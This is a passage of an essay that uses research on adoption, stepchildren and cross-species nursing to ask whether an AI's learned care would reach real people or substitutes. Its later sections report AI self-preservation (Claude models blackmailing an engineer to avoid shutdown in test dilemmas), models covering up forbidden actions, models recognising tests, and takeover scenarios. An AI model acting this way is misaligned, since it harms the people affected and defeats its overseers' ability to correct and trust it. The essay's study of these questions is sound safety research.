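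A later study of siblings found the opposite pattern. *Adoption Status and Parental Investments* (Gibby, Wikle and Thomas, 2021) compared adopted and biological children within the same American families, using two national surveys. In a time-use survey of 1,152 children, parents spent less time each day with adopted children, including less time alone with them. For the other survey, of 34,673 children, the study used private schooling as a measure of spending. For 90% of these children, either all or none of the siblings attended private school. Where siblings differed, the adopted child was less likely to attend.

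The results on schooling therefore depend on roughly 3,500 children and are ambiguous. American public schools must by law provide special education, so a parent might choose one because an adopted child needs more help. The results on time are harder to dismiss. They may differ from Gibson's because Gibby and colleagues recorded ordinary days in childhood. Gibson recorded outcomes such as divorce, so at least some of the children in his study had grown up, and his measures could include help that parents gave after a crisis.

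Segal and colleagues made an even closer comparison, between unrelated siblings of nearly the same age. In 41 pairs with one adopted and one biological child, parents rated the adopted child higher on unfavourable traits but no lower on favourable ones. Segal and colleagues see the higher unfavourable ratings as support for kin selection. The ratings might also be accurate, if adopted children have more difficulties, and a parent who notices a child's problems doesn't necessarily give that child less care.

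These studies show that parents can give an unrelated child about as much care as they give their own. They don't settle whether a small preference for genetic children remains, though Gibby and colleagues provide the best evidence that it does.

### Stepchildren and the way a child arrives

Like adopted children, stepchildren are unrelated to an adult who helps to raise them, but they have fared much worse in some studies. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported in 1985 that stepchildren were 40 times more likely to suffer physical abuse than children living with their genetic parents. Segal and colleagues also cite Daly and Wilson's later figure that stepchildren are up to 100 times more likely to be killed by a stepparent. If genetic parents killed one child in a million each year, a hundredfold increase would mean one stepchild in 10,000. Such killings are rare even among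 stepparents, so the ratio is a poor guide to how most of them behave.

Critics have questioned the ratio itself. The philosopher David Buller argued that officials may be more likely to suspect and record abuse when a stepfather is present. Such a bias could inflate the figures for abuse, but it would have to be extraordinary to produce most of the difference in killings. In 2000 Hans Temrin and his colleagues reported that stepchildren in Sweden were not at greater risk of being killed. Daly and Wilson replied that very young children are at the greatest risk but few of them have stepparents, and that a difference appeared once age was taken into account.

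Brandl, Emmott and Mace (2023), in *Adoption, Fostering, and Parental Absence in Vanuatu*, review evidence that poverty and family size don't explain the worse outcomes of stepchildren, and that stepchildren do worse than half-siblings in the same home. Comparing children within a home gives stronger evidence than comparing families, although the stepchild has usually also lived through a separation or a death that the half-sibling has not. Brandl and colleagues also cite populations in which having a stepparent has no effect or a varying one, perhaps because better resources protect the children.

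Relatedness can't explain why adopted children fare better than stepchildren, since both are unrelated to the adult. Gibson's explanation is that adoptive parents set out to raise a child, whereas a stepparent acquires one while seeking a partner. A stepfather may still invest a good deal to please the child's mother. Mattison, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls*, cite an American study in which social fathers (men in a father's role who were not the biological father) engaged with five-year-olds at least as often as biological fathers did.

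Choice seems to matter outside Western adoption too. Brandl and colleagues cite research from Mali in which foster children were better nourished if the foster mother had asked for them than if circumstances had forced the arrangement. This doesn't prove being wanted improved their care, because women who ask for a child may also have more food. But we would expect this pattern if care depends on whether an adult willingly accepted the parental role.

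### Adopted daughters in Taiwan

Household registers from colonial Taiwan record families who adopted unrelated girls for different purposes. Ethnographers had reported that adoptive families beat and underfed these girls, so in a 2015 study Mattison and colleagues expected more of them to have died. They found that adoption either made no difference to the girls' survival or improved it. Their 2018 study covered 31,066 women, of whom 1,897 had been adopted, and excluded adoptions by close relatives. An adopted girl's risk of dying at any given time was about 30% lower than that of a daughter who stayed with her birth parents.

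Girls adopted as future wives for a son had about a 23% lower risk of death than biological daughters, while girls adopted for other reasons, such as childlessness or the belief that adopting a girl would bring the birth of a son, had a 40% lower risk. Kin selection seems to predict instead that families would take the best care of the intended brides, who would bear their grandchildren. The difference between the two groups of adopted girls was only just statistically significant, and disappeared after adjustment for how many children they later had.

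The registers didn't state the purpose of an adoption, so Mattison and colleagues classed a girl as an intended bride if the family already had a son no more than 15 years older than her. By this definition, every intended bride joined a home with at least one other child. Intended brides had an average of 3.36 adoptive siblings, compared with 0.25 for the other adopted girls, and competition for food and attention could explain their higher mortality.

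The comparison with biological daughters doesn't show that adoption improved a girl's care either, because families may have chosen healthy girls to adopt. Mattison and colleagues also suggest that parents neglected their own daughters, who would need dowries and would then continue another family's line. If so, being wanted in the household protected unrelated adopted girls more than close kinship protected biological daughters.

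### Women who nurse animals

Women also breastfeed young animals, which they can't mistake for children. In 1982 the geographers Frederick Simoons and James Baldwin collected accounts of this practice, many of them from New Guinea and other Pacific islands, Australia and the forests of South America. The animals included piglets, puppies and young monkeys. The accounts came from travellers and ethnographers, so they show that the practice was widespread but not how many women did it.

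Women nursed young animals partly out of affection, particularly where people kept young wild animals as pets, but also for practical reasons. In New Guinea, where pigs were a major form of wealth, nursing could save an orphaned piglet that people would later trade or eat. The Ainu of northern Japan raised bear cubs, which women sometimes nursed, and later killed them in a ceremony. In Europe and elsewhere, women nursed puppies to relieve the pressure of excess milk or to keep their milk flowing.

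Nursing alone does not show that a woman has adopted an animal. The woman who nursed the puppy did so to meet her own need, and the puppy may have had a mother to feed it. The piglet did need milk, but the woman who fed it had not taken on a parent's responsibility for its future. These cases show that infant cues and need can be present without determining how long care lasts or what it is for. People also decide whether the animal is a pet, livestock or a remedy.

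### Where relatedness still matters

Adoption in the Pacific islands provides the best human evidence for the kin hypothesis. Children there often live with adoptive or foster parents while their birth parents are still alive. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that kinship is cultural rather than biological, and that such societies refute kin selection because so many children grow up away from their closest genetic relatives. In 1980 Joan Silk replied with a review of adoption in Oceania, in which she found that most adopters were close relatives of the child. Kin selection predicts that, other things being equal, relatives are more likely to take in a child, which is compatible with parents sometimes giving one up. She also found that families with both adopted and biological children favoured the biological ones when dividing land.

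Brandl and colleagues updated this work with a 2019 survey of 282 children aged 3–11 in Vanuatu. Of the 48 who lived with neither parent, 42 had a relative as their main carer, four had an unrelated carer, and for two the relationship was unclear. Usually the parents had separated or left to find work. The villages consist of interlinked extended families, so most of the available carers were relatives. As with birds that help at their parents' nest, a high share of kin among the carers doesn't by itself show a preference for kin. But the villagers described taking in relatives' children as an obligation.

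It is less clear that the children's daily care suffered. Those living with neither parent averaged 68% in their exams, compared with 74% for those living with both, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. But their female carers had less schooling, which could explain part of the gap. Carers often or always completed reading assignments with 60% of the children living with neither parent, compared with 64% of those living with both.

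People in these islands also create some of their kinship ties through care. Brandl and colleagues quote ethnographers who report that adults in one part of Vanuatu "earn" a share of a child by feeding it, and that children elsewhere become related by "eating out of one basket". Kolshus describes how adoption on the island of Mota gives many people membership of several kin groups, and they can choose which ties to stress. Kin roles assigned in this way can carry duties and rights. Villagers told Brandl and colleagues that an adopted child is a full member of the household and entitled to its property.

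But descent can become important again when land is scarce. Some families on Mota now leave decisions about land to men who were never adopted out, because they suspect adopted-out men of divided loyalties. Evidence from Oceania and elsewhere suggests that relatedness affects who takes in a child and who inherits more than it affects how well a willing carer looks after the child from day to day. People who have accepted the role of parent can respond to an unrelated child's needs for decades, while genetic parents may neglect a daughter they don't want.

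## What the evidence implies for whether an AI's care would reach real people

Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of which expresses concern for other people. Researchers who expect AI to become more powerful than humanity disagree about what would happen if some of that concern carried over. A powerful AI might be kind to real people, or it might be kind only to things that resemble them, such as simulated people who are easier to please.

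Adoption looks like a hopeful precedent, because it shows that care which evolved for an animal's own young can reach others that need it.

### Cows and "cow-shaped objects"

The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed this question online with Nate Soares, who thinks an AI far more intelligent than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. Christiano argued that humans care at least a little about the weak creatures they meet. In his example, we want actual cows to get what they want, and we try to work out what that is. If we only liked how cows look, specially designed "cow-shaped objects" might satisfy us better.

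Christiano was defending only a tiny amount of kindness. If an AI controlled the resources of many star systems, even a trillionth of them might be enough for humanity to live well. He thinks humans would collectively give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. Since humans are the only example we have of such intelligent minds, he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

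One objection is that human kindness is just misfired care for kin or babies, and an AI has neither. Christiano replied that training selects AIs in its own ways, for instance by rewarding them for doing what people like, and that this seems as likely to produce kindness as human evolution was. He also noted that people can tell kin from strangers and still care a little about strangers. Human adoption supports this second point, since people who adopt a stranger's child know that it isn't theirs.

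Christiano's comparison between training and evolution is less convincing. A parent whose chicks only looked well fed left few descendants, so selection favoured care that kept young alive. An AI in training, however, can earn approval for an answer that only looks helpful. Christiano could reply that AIs also learn by imitating people whose kindness is real, but an AI might copy only the appearance of that kindness.

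Soares doubts that humans are kind in the sense Christiano meant. He might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that also led them to become wiser and learn about friendship. Human kindness comes mixed with ideas about what others should become, and Soares expects an AI's ideas about us to be much stranger than ours about fish. He also thinks an AI might spend even a very small budget for humans on something similar that it valued slightly more.

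Christiano answered that most people trying to help a creature would try something else if they saw that it hated the help. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. Soares moved slightly towards him, coming to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep existing people alive and reshape them to suit its own preferences.

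Another participant, Oliver Habryka, raised the possibility that an AI that cared about something human-like might prefer an exaggerated version of it, as a bird might prefer an exaggerated egg or gape. He speculated that for a system trained on text, this might be a mind that produces internet text even better than people do. Real people would then be poor examples of what the AI cared about. Habryka also doubted that a special concern for beings that already exist would survive long reflection, even in humans. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, found this implausible because he thought most people would still want to preserve existing people who didn't want to die.

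### Many ways to care a little

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. They mostly expect that an AI wouldn't come to want free people to get what they want. They argue that even if it did, its other preferences would probably distort this one. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might want to change us too.

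They list ways an AI's slight care for people might turn out badly. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for it. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, or move everyone's mind into a simulation and leave the simulation to whoever seizes control of it. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

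The nematode example is about who receives care, and evidence about lookalikes also bears mainly on that question. Most of the other examples are about what the carer thinks is good for the recipient. An AI could be devoted to real people and still harm them, as the capuchins on Jicarón harmed real howler infants by carrying them until the infants starved.

The list shows many ways that caring a little can go wrong, but not how likely each one is. There are also many ways to misunderstand a request for a cold drink, yet most people bring one. If Anyone Builds It explains this by the many values that people share without noticing. The two sides disagree about how much of that shared background an AI would absorb from human data. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers could in principle build an AI that does what people mean, but they think this unlikely with present methods, which train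 systems whose inner workings nobody understands well.

### The argument from adoption

Put as premises, the hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Care that evolved for an animal's own young can extend to unrelated young, even those of another species.
2. When it does, it goes to real young in need rather than to lookalikes.
3. It would still go to real young if lookalikes with stronger cues were available.
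4. An AI that learned kindness from human data would resemble these carers in the ways that matter.
5. So the AI's kindness would reach real people.

Animals clearly care for unrelated young, but accepting many kinds of infant doesn't mean they identify infants accurately. A deer will approach a crying seal pup because she checks only a few features of the sound, which a loudspeaker can reproduce. A carer that accepts another species' infant because its criteria are loose may also accept something that only resembles an infant. Some cross-species adoptions are therefore evidence against the claim that carers can distinguish real young from imitations.

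Wild animals nearly always direct parental care to real young, but this is partly because little else around them cries or gapes like an infant. One cardinal fed a gaping goldfish for days. Human adopters are better evidence on whether an AI's care would reach real people, since they can find out what a child is and what it needs, and they keep caring for years.

Even animals that adopt other species' young have rarely had to choose between a real infant and a substitute with stronger cues. The Szczecin blackbird came close, if the fieldfare chicks drew him away from his own by begging louder, but the fieldfares were real chicks too. Birds can't make a substitute that begs louder than a real chick, whereas a powerful AI might be able to make whatever best fitted its preferences.

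This matters because a small error in what a carer values can be harmless until a substitute exists. Suppose that an AI values help to real people at 1 per unit of resources and help to simulated companions at 1.2. If it can't make companions, everything goes to people. If it can, and each further unit is always worth the same to it, it does best by giving people nothing. But suppose each further unit is worth less than the one before, so that the total value of spending a share *x* on people and the rest on companions is

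$$\sqrt{x} + 1.2\sqrt{1-x}$$

The best share for people is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1.2²), or about 41%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Christiano and Soares can expect opposite results from the same imperfect kindness. Christiano pictures a mind with many preferences that each get some share of its resources. Soares suspects that a nearby preference would take the share meant for us.

Attachment to particular people could also give an AI less reason to replace them with substitutes. The vampire bat that adopted her dead companion's pup groomed that pup far more than any other, and a parent who loves a particular child won't normally swap it for a cuter one. But animals also recognise individuals through cues, which is why a ewe will accept an orphan wearing her dead lamb's skin.

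### Whether an AI would copy the care or only its expression

The remaining premise, that an AI would resemble human carers in the ways that matter, is the hardest to assess. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* (2026) argues that it wouldn't. Anthropic trains Claude, its family of AI models, partly by strengthening a warm, caring character from the many in human writing. According to the essay, human empathy comes from kin selection and from having similar brains, since seeing a friend's distress produces some of the same distress in us. Neither applies to an AI, so its aim might be closer to playing the character well. Given enough power, it might create large numbers of digital, human-like beings to have engaging conversations with.

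The essay compares the AI to an actor who shadows a grieving man for a week and copies him perfectly. A doctor then offers to cure the man's parent for $100,000. The man pays at once, but the actor refuses because he was only doing a job.

One reader replied that the comparison to an actor assumes there is somebody behind the character. A language model trained only to predict text has no permanent personality of its own, so there may be no actor with other plans. The reader added that when engineers train one neural network to copy another's complex behaviour, the copy normally learns as much as its capacity and training allow, so it is unclear why it would learn everything about kindness except the concern. This is a fair challenge, but later training to complete difficult tasks could give a model aims that don't come from the character it copied.

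The essay's appeal to kin selection is weak. Another reader pointed out that hunter-gatherer groups of 50–100 people would have an average relatedness of only about 1–2%. Under Hamilton's rule, a random member would have to gain 50–100 times what the helper loses. Humans evidently have other reasons to cooperate.

A better way to tell care from its performance is to look at help that the recipient won't appreciate. The essay gives the example of taking a pet to the vet, and predicts that an AI trained to seem caring would be less willing to do the equivalent for people. But people often write about parents taking unwilling children to the doctor, so an AI might imitate this kind of help too, and a familiar example wouldn't show whether it cares.

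### Care that adjusts to need

Adjusting to need is stronger evidence than adoption that care follows more than infant signals. Hens grew agitated when they knew a place was dangerous for their chicks, however the chicks behaved, so they were responding to more than a cry. Gibson found that parents invested more in adopted children who had greater difficulties, which also suggests that care can follow need. A carer that responds to need would be harder to satisfy with a loudspeaker or a doll, because neither has needs to meet.

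The equivalent evidence for an AI would be that it notices a problem a person hasn't mentioned, changes its help as the problem changes, and stops helping when the person no longer needs it. It should also do this when nobody is likely to find out or approve. An AI that only produced caring words would have no reason to do these things, unless it had also learned to imitate them.

Still, care that follows need doesn't single out the people who already exist. An AI could create new beings with needs and devote itself to them. If those beings could really suffer or flourish, caring for them wouldn't be a mistake, as feeding a loudspeaker is, but it could leave existing people with nothing. Kindness as Christiano defines it avoids this because it is concern for whatever weak agents actually exist, a narrower condition than concern for anyone in need.

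An AI could also be wrong about what people need. The loons fed eider ducklings, which normally don't need to be fed. Human parents make such mistakes too, but their children grow up and can refuse. People might not be able to refuse an AI much more powerful than they are.

### Whether several cues make care harder to fool

Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that human parents are hard to fool because their care depends on many cues. In some birds, a single missing cue can stop a parent from feeding a healthy chick, and a cuckoo can exploit the few cues that matter. A human mother responds to her child's face, voice and smell, and to more abstract signs of well-being, such as a smile or being told that everything is fine. If she finds all of these rewarding, she may come to care about what they have in common, the child's welfare. Developers might similarly reward an AI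 for many signs that people are doing well.

Whether several cues help depends on how the carer combines them. Suppose a real child shows each of three independent cues 95% of the time, and a chance lookalike shows each 10% of the time.

| What the carer requires | Real children accepted | Lookalikes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One particular cue | 95% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 99.99% | 27% |
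| Any two of the three | 99% | 2.8% |
| All three | 86% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the three cues excludes more lookalikes and rejects fewer real children than relying on one. Requiring all three excludes even more lookalikes but rejects more real children than requiring two. Rats seem to use a flexible rule, so they can still care for a pup when a cue is missing, but they can also accept a baby mouse.

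The calculation assumes that lookalikes get their cues by chance. Someone who designs a lookalike can give it all three cues, and could add a fourth or fifth if they were needed. An AI looking for the best way to satisfy its own preferences would be in the designer's position.

A learned concept could do better than any fixed list, because new evidence can change how it is applied. A mother who understands that her smiling child is seriously ill doesn't stop worrying because of the smile. If an AI's care depended on such a concept, the AI would act differently when shown that a companion was fake or a smile was forced. But an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it, just as a fraudster may understand very well what would benefit a victim.

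Critics of the several-cues argument point to pets, which satisfy some people's wish to care for something small and cost less than children. Pets show that care can move to a more convenient recipient, although they are real animals with real needs rather than lookalikes. They also have drawbacks, so a future substitute that was more rewarding than a child in every way would be a harder test. A parent already attached to a child might still refuse it.

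Others doubt that human infant care is mostly instinctive. They think it starts from fairly simple reactions, such as disliking the sound of crying, and that people learn the rest from their culture. That would help explain why parenting differs so much between societies. If they are right, an AI could also learn to care from human writing, which describes parenting norms in great detail, but only if learning the norms also makes the AI want to follow them.

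### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, proposed in August 2025 that developers try to give AI maternal instincts. He told a conference in Las Vegas that capable AI agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control (Fortune, 2025). So he thought it was a mistake to rely on dominating them, and wanted developers to make them care about people. He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

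According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, Hinton added that most caring AIs wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is plausible, since a loving mother would probably refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her child. But an AI devoted to simulated people would have the same reason to keep its preferences, so the argument only shows that care might last once it is directed at real people. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton also said he didn't know how to create such instincts.

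The animal evidence makes mothers a less reassuring model for AI care than they may seem. A ewe will butt away a hungry orphan she would have accepted hours earlier, and prairie dogs nursing their own pups kill their relatives' pups. Maternal care also usually fades as the young grow up. A baby can influence its mother because her ancestors left more descendants when they responded to their babies. Humans and AIs have no such shared history, so developers would have to make AIs respond to people in some other way.

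Adoptive parents, who know that the child is unrelated, may be a better model. But they usually want to raise a child before they adopt, and Hinton's problem is how to produce that wish in an AI.

Hinton repeated the proposal in 2026, saying that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. TechCentral.ie objects that this is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and involves self-sacrifice. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would address part of that objection, but not the worry that people who can't dismiss their carer depend entirely on the carer being right about what is good for them. Some critics add that a good parent prepares a child for independence, whereas Hinton's comparison seems to leave humanity in permanent infancy.

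If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* argues against expecting AI to look after people because they created it. Few species have offspring that care for their parents. It links the human habit to long childhoods and to older relatives' help in raising the young, which gave a genetic advantage to people who looked after those relatives. An AI has no such history. It could still learn a sense of duty to parents from human writing, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to acquire at best something loosely related, such as a wish to preserve its creators whether or not they wanted that.

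### What is known about present systems

Experiments on current AI can at least show whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

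Training on examples much less like the test worked at least as well. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, but in the tests the AI itself faced the dilemma. This training nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with about a tenth as much text as the first set of examples. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

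Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out those principles and describes the character Anthropic hopes its training will produce. In one experiment, a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

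These results count against the view that training can only teach an AI to pass the tests it has practised, but such success is far from routine. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Present training evidently doesn't always protect people outside the conversation.

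The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training had narrow effects. Neither shows whether an AI cares about real people. A model can refuse to blackmail an engineer because it follows a rule, because it plays a character who wouldn't do so, or because it is concerned about him. It might also have recognised the scene as a test. None of the dilemmas gave the model a choice between helping people and making something it might like better.

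Some findings suggest that the model can differ from the character it plays. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name. Models trained on the documents about Claude's principles also answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. This difference persisted even when the training included high-quality answers in line with those principles, and it remained in the later model Claude Opus 4.5. These findings fit the worry that an AI might express care only while playing a particular part. But people also behave differently in different roles, so such differences don't prove that there is no concern behind the character.

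Good behaviour in current AI models settles little about how future ones will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned. He even found it hard to choose between trusting the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, one of his favourite models, and those of a typical human. He was still very worried about future systems.

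A more relevant experiment might give AI agents wide freedom in an elaborate game world. Some characters would have needs they didn't express, while others would need nothing yet constantly reward the agents with gratitude. Researchers could let the agents create more of the grateful characters and see whether the agents neglected the others. If care for real people breaks down once better substitutes are available, signs of this might appear well before an AI could take over the world. However, capable models often recognise tests, and if an agent knows that every character is simulated, neglecting some of them doesn't show that it would neglect real people.
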